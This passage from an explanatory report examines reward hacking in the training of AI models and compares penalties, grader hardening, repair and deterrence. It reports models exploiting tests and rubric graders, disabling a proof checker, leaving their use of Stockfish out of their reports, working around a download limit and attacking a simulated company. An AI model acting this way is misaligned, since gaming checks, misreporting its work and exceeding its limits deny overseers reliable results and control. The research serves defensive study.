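A simulation of insulin dosing showed why the penalty should cover the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time acts much like the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalising only differences in actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, while penalising differences in both actions and situations cut the shortfall by about a third. This also matters for coding agents because they take many steps.

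Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chatbot, using a small learned reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The policy trained with the χ² penalty again beat the reference policy, scoring 16.94 against 16.37, while the policy trained with no penalty scored 9.16. They didn't train a policy on the larger model for comparison because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack that model too.

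### Training against the worst case

The bound above holds for any true reward with the right correlation, but the training rule still optimises one particular proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, have the policy maximise its reward under the least favourable true reward that fits the correlation. An imagined adversary picks that reward after seeing the policy. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, and it leaves the policy with a gain of

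*r* × *G* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *G*²).

This estimate is tighter. On the easier Django task, it raises the guaranteed improvement of the always-honest policy from 55 to 64 percentage points, closer to the actual improvement of 70. But both formulas are positive only when *G* exceeds √(1 − *r*²) × √*D*, so the newer one can't guarantee an improvement for any policy that the older one couldn't.

The researchers compared the two methods in the same simulations. Scores are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0.

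| Simulation | True reward, older method | True reward, worst-case method | Worst case, older method | Worst case, worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The worst-case method greatly reduced the possible damage but yielded somewhat less true reward for traffic and the chatbot. Every worst case was still below 0, so the guarantee didn't rule out reward hacking in any of the four simulations, even though true reward improved in all of them.

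A narrower version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Under that assumption, the worst case became positive for traffic (0.20) and the pandemic (0.65). It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary could also use features of the true reward that the proxy omitted. Listing every feature that might matter can fail in the same way as listing exploits, because the list may leave something out.

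Both methods also need a value for *r*, and nobody has a principled way to choose it when the true reward is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the penalty weight that gave the most true reward, which developers normally can't measure. Liu and colleagues picked the value with the best worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward and led to a good choice for traffic. But the choice matters a great deal, since only two of the nine values they tried for traffic produced a policy better than the reference.

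They suggest estimating *r* by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. For coding, that would mean having people check some of its attempts. Rare exploits make this risky. If the reference policy cheats in 1% of attempts, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no cheating. The estimated correlation would then be 1 and the penalty would disappear.

### What happened with coding models

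Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) built CATCH, the collection of hackable coding problems from which Lu and colleagues made their training tasks. Lu and colleagues report that χ² constraints of Laidlaw's kind and gradient regularisation both reduced coding accuracy in the CATCH experiments. Gradient regularisation, also a general training rule, steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model make little difference to the reward.

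Lu and colleagues themselves tested a more common constraint, a penalty that chatbot developers often add based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old frequencies. With the penalty, the average hacking rate over the whole run fell only from 36.9% to 30.5%, and hacking began to rise sharply at step 83 instead of step 72. In the last ten steps, about two-thirds of attempts were hacks with or without the penalty. The honest success rate on new tasks was 8.4% with the penalty and 9.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

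The logarithm in the KL penalty helps explain its weak effect. Lu and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.05. At that weight, if an exploit goes from one attempt in a thousand to every attempt on a task with a reward of 1 for passing, the penalty on whole answers is only about 0.35. A χ² penalty rises much faster when rare behaviour becomes common, but it penalises rare honest solutions in the same way.

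A heavier KL penalty can stop hacking by preventing most learning. In a separate coding experiment, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 49.8% without a penalty. Raising the KL weight suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a case where a strong KL penalty did harm. Without the penalty, training made wrong answers rarer among those the verifier accepted. The penalty cancelled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper's explanation, which matches the Django example, is that the penalty holds the policy to the reference policy's mix of right and wrong answers among those that pass. This helps only if that mix is better than the one training would have reached without the penalty.

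Tuning the weight more carefully doesn't always help. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in small grid worlds: a cautious reference policy, one that hacked the reward, and one trained on the true reward. It checked whether any weight on a Laidlaw-style penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. In many cases, no weight did. The harder Django task has the same problem, since the honest and cheating policies tie at every weight.

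Developers can loosen the constraint by updating the reference policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference policy during chatbot training worked better than gradually weakening the KL penalty. Resetting gives the policy room to improve, but if the policy has already started to hack the reward, the new reference will include that behavior.

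### Graders that read and can be persuaded

Most successful repairs in coding rely on running programs. Nobody can test an essay, a research plan or a design by running it, so companies have another model grade it. Often the grader works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question, and the reward is roughly the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. Using a model as the grader brings back the learned proxies that worried Hendrycks and his coauthors in 2021. A sandbox can keep the policy away from the grader's files, but the grader still has to read the answer, which can mislead it.

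*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as the true quality plus bias plus random noise. The noise averages out over many attempts but the bias remains, so a policy can learn to exploit a grader that favours long answers, flattery, or claims that the answer is correct. Wong and colleagues' simulated and real monitors also differed in whether their errors were random or biased.

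Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much of a policy's progress came from fooling its grader in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

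With the weak grader, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the rejected share stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, and the HealthBench score kept improving. The panel could be wrong too, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

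Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak grader made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer covered only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. A better grader therefore reduces the problem considerably, but the remaining errors are systematic, so they don't average out.

The rubrics also had gaps. Even after training with the stronger grader, leading models rated the trained policy above the untrained one when they used the rubric, but below it when they judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This resembles the problem of incomplete tests in coding tasks, since a grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse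 answer if the rubric doesn't cover its faults.

Rubrics may still be better than the alternatives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Chasing the Tail* that rubric-based rewards substantially reduced over-optimisation, where further gains in the proxy make the real result worse. This is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' findings, since a reward can be harder to exploit than others and still be unsafe.

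Researchers have begun to adapt both hardening and general training rules to rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each step, so the policy's target keeps changing. All answers to a question are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. This method needs no list of exploits and no reference policy, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

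### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Developers can also test a model grader before training by giving it bad answers. Some graders accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a maths problem. A list of such failures doesn't show which ones will matter. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a way to predict this.

For each type of bad answer, they measured how often the grader accepted it and how often the untrained policy produced it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of answers per training step, 256 in these experiments, to get the expected number of rewarded bad answers per step, which they call the exposure. If a policy writes "{" in 2% of its answers and the grader accepts it half the time, the exposure is about 2.6.

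They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven graders. In all 12 runs where the policy came to exploit the grader, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The grader's acceptance rate alone predicted the first flaw exploited in only six of these runs. For ten further runs, they recorded their predictions before training, and nine were correct.

A grader's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether a policy would exploit it. Fine-tuning one grader raised that accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. This was because the fine-tuned version accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. No policy exploited the most resistant grader, which accepted each of the bad answers on at most 0.4% of problems.

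The evidence is good for a narrow claim. The untrained policy almost never produced these answers (19 times in 174,760 attempts), so the researchers had to teach it to produce them. When they didn't, it did not exploit the grader within 300 training steps. They also worked from a list of 14 known types of bad answer, and exposure predicted only the first exploit. In three of the ten additional runs, the policy was mainly exploiting a flaw with lower exposure but a higher acceptance rate by the end. Developers can use exposure to decide which known flaw to fix first, but not to judge when they have fixed enough.

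### What each approach has to assume

The constraint methods don't require anyone to know the exploits, but they need a reference policy that already behaves well and a reasonable estimate of how closely the proxy follows the goal. They suit driving and insulin dosing, where typical drivers and existing dosing programs provide a sensible reference and a modest improvement on it is valuable. Hardening doesn't need a good reference policy, but somebody has to find the exploit and distinguish it from honest work. It suits coding, where an attacker can try thousands of patches and a program can compare the results.

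Lu and colleagues tried both approaches on the same coding tasks, and hardening did far better. The policy with the KL penalty solved 22.5% of new tasks within eight attempts, less than half as many as the policy trained with online repair and shared patches. The experiment compared one of the simpler constraints with a repair system built for these particular flaws, so the gap might be smaller with a better constraint or with exploits that are harder to find.

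Hardening also helps the constraint methods, because closing an exploit strengthens the correlation they depend on. If the fixed string is the only exploit on the Django task, a test that rejects it makes passing correlate perfectly with fixing Django, and the penalty can drop to zero.

Both assumptions are harder to meet for an essay or a research plan. Developers can estimate the correlation only from the judgements of people or stronger models, and they need the same judgements to recognise an exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues could show that GPT-4o-mini had been fooled because they had three better graders to compare it with, but a company that uses its best model to grade that model's successor has no better graders for comparison.

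## Can repair keep pace as models become more capable?

Anthropic's August 31, 2026 post describing its rollback, freeze and pause started an argument about how far such repairs can go. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation asked alignment researchers what the post implied for the strategy of "just fix the RL envs", which Shavit called "a large fraction of my remaining prosaic-alignment hope". Prosaic alignment means making AI systems of roughly the present kind behave well by ordinary engineering.

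Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both named their training environments as a source of the summer's incidents. Redwood Research, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate, thought that OpenAI's agents were seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. If the models learned to chase scores in flawed environments, there was some reason to hope that fixing those environments would reduce the behavior.

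Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that companies should repair much more than they do, but that they can't finish the job and that finishing it wouldn't be enough. On the first point, Mowshowitz deferred to roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. Cutting the share of hackable environments from 10% to 1% would probably pay off, in Mowshowitz's view, but nobody will reach zero. (The 10% comes from Anthropic's April freeze and is too high for this purpose, since it wasn't limited to exploits.)

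Anthropic trained a model on 80 hackable environments, and as the model learned to cheat, its overall score on an automated alignment audit improved slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20, where lower is better. Mowshowitz concluded from this that reducing cheating is unlikely to fix a model's other problems, and that the audit is flawed. The second conclusion seems safer, since the same model attacked a simulated company to get an answer. A developer therefore can't use a good audit score as a sign that its environments are clean enough.

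### Deterrence where flaws remain

Mowshowitz is almost certainly right that some flaws will remain. Xiaomi attacked its environments until its hack agent could no longer break any of them. Yet CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released had leaks in their git logs. They don't say whether a policy could have used the leaks during training, and they are seeking support for their own auditing team. But git history is the best-known leak, so finding it in even a smaller share of the environments would be a poor result.

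A commenter on Mowshowitz's post replied that companies don't need to eliminate every opportunity to cheat. As with ordinary policing, they only need to make cheating not worth the risk. The commenter argued that a model won't try to cheat if the company usually catches and punishes attempts and the model can't tell which ones would go undetected.

Suppose an exploit works on 10% of tasks and earns a reward of 1. If failed attempts to cheat aren't penalized, cheating earns 0.1 on average, which is more than the 0.02 that honest work earns on a hard task where it passes 2% of the time. With a penalty of 1 for every failed attempt to cheat, cheating earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Even a penalty of 0.11 brings the average down to about zero. If the monitor catches only one failed attempt in ten, the penalty must be ten times as large, about 1.1, which still seems manageable.

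The weak point is the assumption that the model can't tell which tasks are exploitable. The table is based on 1,000 tasks, 100 of them exploitable, and on the assumptions that the monitor catches every failed attempt and that honest work on these tasks would earn nothing.

| What the model can tell | Tasks it cheats on | Attempts that succeed | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10% | 0.11 |
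| Spots 80% of exploitable tasks, misjudges 5% of sound ones | 125 | 64% | 1.8 |
| Spots 95% of exploitable tasks, misjudges 1% of sound ones | 104 | 91% | 10.6 |

Training itself teaches the model to make this distinction. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so an exploit that works on one task scores above that task's average no matter how often cheating fails elsewhere. The commenter saw this problem too, and named learning which 10% of environments are exploitable as one of the two ways deterrence could fail. (The other was that nobody detects or punishes attempts in the remaining 90%.)

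Larger penalties are a poor answer, because monitors also flag honest work. If the penalty is 10.6 and the monitor flags 5% of honest solutions, a correct solution earns only 0.42 on average. An honest attempt that fails loses 0.53 on average if the monitor flags it equally often, so on hard tasks the model would earn more by giving up. Wong and colleagues saw something like this when some models gave only wrong answers under their strongest penalty.

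The commenter's better idea, the sting, is for a company to repair tasks that the policy has already exploited but leave them looking the same, so that the old signs of an easy exploit become unreliable. If half of the 80 exploits in the table's second row stop working, only 32% of the model's attempts succeed and the necessary penalty drops from 1.8 to about 0.5. Another commenter suggested recreating, token for token, the situations in which models had misbehaved and rewarding the models for acting properly. Both methods turn old flaws into useful training material, but they work only for flaws that somebody has found.

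Deterrence cannot stop an undiscovered exploit that works every time, because it never fails or triggers the monitor. Deterrence also teaches a model to weigh its chances, which encourages reward-seeking. It can keep a training run usable despite leftover flaws, but the company still has to find more of those flaws as models become more capable.

### Finding the flaw, fixing it and rewinding

Some of the optimism about repair rests on doing it repeatedly within a training run. Anthropic's February rollback is a simple case. A more systematic version, which has also come up in online discussions of alignment, starts from a measure of reward hacking based on the model's internal activity:

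1. Developers track the measure during training and stop the run when it starts to rise.
2. They look at the environments in the batches where it rose, especially those the model has suddenly begun to pass.
3. They read the attempts, identify the exploit, and fix every environment with the same flaw.
4. They build a classifier for the exploit and use it to check what else the model can suddenly solve.
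5. They return to a copy of the model from before the rise and continue with the repaired environments.

Its proponent concedes that it could produce a model that cheats in ways the measure misses, but argues that this would happen only by chance, because the measure never enters the reward. Keeping the measure out of the reward is an important advantage over using a monitor as a penalty. Still, discarding every run in which the measure rises is a form of selection.

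Suppose that in some stretch of training there is a 75% chance that the model learns a visible hack, a 5% chance that it learns a hidden one, and a 20% chance that it learns neither. If the developers only rewind and retry until measured hacking stays low, the chance of ending with the hidden hack is 5 in 25, or 20%. If they also repair the environments, so that the chance of a visible hack falls to 5% and the chance of learning neither rises to 90%, the hidden hack ends up in the final model about 5% of the time. Most of the improvement comes from the repairs, and rewinding without them would raise the chance of a hidden hack from 5% to 20%.

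The method also requires time to react. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic lost only three days because such habits have so far developed gradually. He worries that more capable models will eventually acquire them abruptly. An abrupt change is easy to rewind if the measure detects it, but it is more dangerous if the model gains the ability to act outside its sandbox at the same time.

### How much work a large repair takes

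OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier models went from solving 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to solving 80.3% in eight months. An environment that is suitably hard today may be too easy within a year, so a company keeps needing harder tasks, and each comes with tests that nobody has yet tried to exploit.

OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repairing 391 and discarding 89. That total of 480 (66%) counts faults in the grading files as well as in the tasks. In the last round, two automated audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, about two hours per task. They rejected the flags outright on 45 tasks. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had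 to solve the task from the new text.

Better agents also uncovered more faults. One audit compared each instruction with its tests and reference solution. The other ran strong agents on every task, examined their failures, and found 39 faulty tasks that the first had missed. Some faults become visible only when an agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. As models improve, they will expose such faults in tasks that earlier models were too weak to solve.

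The labour looks affordable. Spread over all 731 tasks, 404 hours is about 33 minutes each, or $55 per task at an assumed $100 an hour. A training task usually costs $200 to $2,000. At 33 minutes each, 100,000 tasks would take about 28 people working for a year, and finding that many engineers who can judge unfamiliar code in several languages may be harder than paying them. The real figures would be higher, because the 404 hours leave out an earlier round in which engineers revised many of the 387 tasks that another automated audit had flagged.

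The repaired benchmark still had many exploits. Rajan sampled 100 of its tasks and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack each one twice, once seeing only what the agent sees and once seeing the tests as well. The model hacked 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but instead contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option meant to reject untrusted arguments, but the option rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

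The engineers spent the 404 hours mainly making the tasks fair to honest agents, not writing new tests, so these exploits don't mean the time was wasted. But a company that bought environments with this history of expert review could easily assume they were sound.

Automated repair, however, is cheap. Rajan produced a new test for each of the 23 hacked tasks and ran it to confirm that the reference solution passes and the hack fails. In another audit, Rajan examined 384 rewarded attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a public training set released by Nvidia, found nine wrong fixes and wrote a working test for each, all for $2.51 in model fees. The hacker-fixer loops of Zeng and colleagues were similarly cheap. These prices come from single studies, so they don't show whether repair is getting cheaper, and they cover only the faults that the attacker found.

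Maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, have started to treat repair as permanent maintenance. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a workflow that uses each task's specification, records of past attempts and user complaints to label defects, attach evidence and propose fixes. The maintainers decide which fixes to accept, and the accepted ones went into version 2.1. But when Rajan replayed 142 passing runs from the version 2 leaderboard, four were wrong, and version 2.1 had fixed none of them. Tasks that rely on live online services can also change after someone has checked them.

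The volume of work therefore looks like the more manageable part of the problem. Models can write attacks and tests far faster than people can, and the fees are small compared with the cost of training. Deciding whether a particular test is right is harder to scale, and that is what the engineers spent two hours per task doing.

### Training on easier tasks

A company could also reduce the need for repair by reducing the temptation to cheat. *We need to RL less*, an online essay, argues that today's models chase scores because companies train them on tasks at the edge of their ability, which they nearly always fail. It draws on the blogger 1a3orn, who cites Anthropic's finding that activity resembling desperation appears inside a model as it keeps failing tests, and that this activity is linked to sidestepping them. The essay proposes training on tasks that a model passes about once in four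 tries.

GRPO's arithmetic is a less psychological reason to expect this to help. When an exploit is the only attempt to pass in a group of 16, its advantage is 3.9. If four honest attempts also pass, that drops to 1.5, and the update reinforces each of them as strongly as the exploit. Easier problems reduced but didn't end hacking in experiments by Wong and colleagues and by Wu and Tang. Consistent with this, Anthropic's deliberately corrupted model cheated in 97% of cases when the task was impossible, up from 37%.

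The main objection is that hard tasks also make models more capable. A commenter on the essay asked Claude Fable how a mechanic in a video game worked. When the model couldn't find an answer on the web, it located a copy of the game's decompiled code, worked around a download limit and read through 84 megabytes of it. The commenter doubted that anyone would give up this kind of persistence.

Another commenter suggested how the trade might still be worthwhile. If an easy task added a tenth as much capability as a hard one but only a hundredth as much misalignment, ten times as many easy tasks would give the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If they were right, the model would have less incentive to hack each task, but the company would have ten times as many environments to check.

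### Telling an exploit from a solution

Every method so far assumes that somebody can recognise an exploit. This is easy for a fixed string in Django, but other cases are harder. Of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 were hacked. On another 35, a patch passed but the checks couldn't determine whether it was correct. The share of tasks that this attacker could hack is therefore between 23% and 58%. No person labelled any of these patches, so the range depends only on tests and models.

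Comparing a patch with the reference solution reduces such doubts but doesn't remove them. Among the training patches that Rajan's model reviewers judged harmless, 15 followed the written issue more closely than the reference did. For two of the nine wrong fixes from Nvidia's set, the tests checked only unrelated work that the original programmer had included in the same change, so a patch that ignored the issue got full reward.

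Sometimes deciding what a grader should accept requires expertise that code auditors are unlikely to have. One scientific grader in Rajan's audit accepts a susceptibility map, a reconstructed image of a physical property, even if every value is too large by a factor of 1.34. The grader has to allow some error because standard methods for making these maps are known to underestimate the values. Rajan left it unrepaired because a specialist has to decide how much error to allow.

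In other cases, the instruction is unclear about what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra learns that it is being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used Stockfish, a strong chess program, in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. When Hoang added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, Astra played five games without Stockfish and lost them all.

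Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. The result supports this, since Astra followed the rule once it was explicit, even though it lost by doing so. But Astra never mentioned the program in its final reports on the original games, which is harder to reconcile with an innocent misunderstanding. An auditor who saw only the moves and the result could not tell whether Astra had made an innocent mistake.

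People can still settle most of these cases with enough time, because they understand the code, the chess and the science. They will find it harder when a model writes software or designs experiments that its overseers can't follow. There may be no human reference solution to compare with, and a strange but brilliant method may look much like an exploit. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that cheating is part of a continuum of behaviours that earn reward, not a natural category, and that smarter models get better at generalising from one part of the continuum to another. If so, a ban on the forms of cheating that people recognise would cover less and less of what the model can do.

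This limit is less severe where a formal rule defines success. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan's attacker got a false proof past the proof-checking language Lean by writing a command that switched off the final check. Recognising the trick took no mathematical insight, because the proof fails once the check is back on. Such a grader could oversee a prover that is far better than any mathematician. Nobody has a comparable rule for an essay, a business plan or most software.

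### Who gains from a repair

Companies have commercial reasons to fix exploits that spoil training. Liu and colleagues' coding agent did better on new tasks when trained with stronger tests, and a model that visibly cheats annoys customers. Companies may have less reason to fix subtle flaws. Zhang found that training a small model on leaky tests caused almost no loss of skill. If that holds more widely, a test suite that occasionally rewards wrong code does its owner little commercial harm, even if it also teaches the model something about what graders overlook.

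Vendors have even less reason to harden their environments, because buyers can't easily see what they are getting. In Latent Space, Auriel Wright, who works on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes people pitching "broken software" as training environments. It throws random errors, gives results that vary with timing, and goes down under light load. Vendors who ship faults that show up on the first day of use are unlikely to spend weeks looking for an exploit that only a more capable model will find.

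Outsiders correct some flaws in public benchmarks. After hacking nine tasks in DeepSWE, Rajan sent its maintainers a verified test for each. But an employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Most of those environments stay private, so outsiders can't look for hacks in them.

Repairing environments competes for staff with research that makes models more capable. Citing conversations with employees, CMLKevin and Sun say that Chinese AI companies assign too few people to checking environments. By their account, project leads want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and most people consider slower development too great a disadvantage. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. Mowshowitz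 makes a similar complaint about Western companies, and thinks even Anthropic has given safety less priority than would serve its own business interests over the next 3 to 12 months.

Anthropic's conduct is partial evidence against the more pessimistic version of this argument. It froze its environments in April, months before the incidents that embarrassed it. On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a pause in releases gives staff more time to find flaws only if the next models' training on new environments also slows.

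Buyers could also hold back part of the price until a task has survived attacks by a model released after the sale. Vendors would then have a reason to look for flaws that nobody can yet exploit, though they would still be paid only for resisting attacks that the buyer can recognise.
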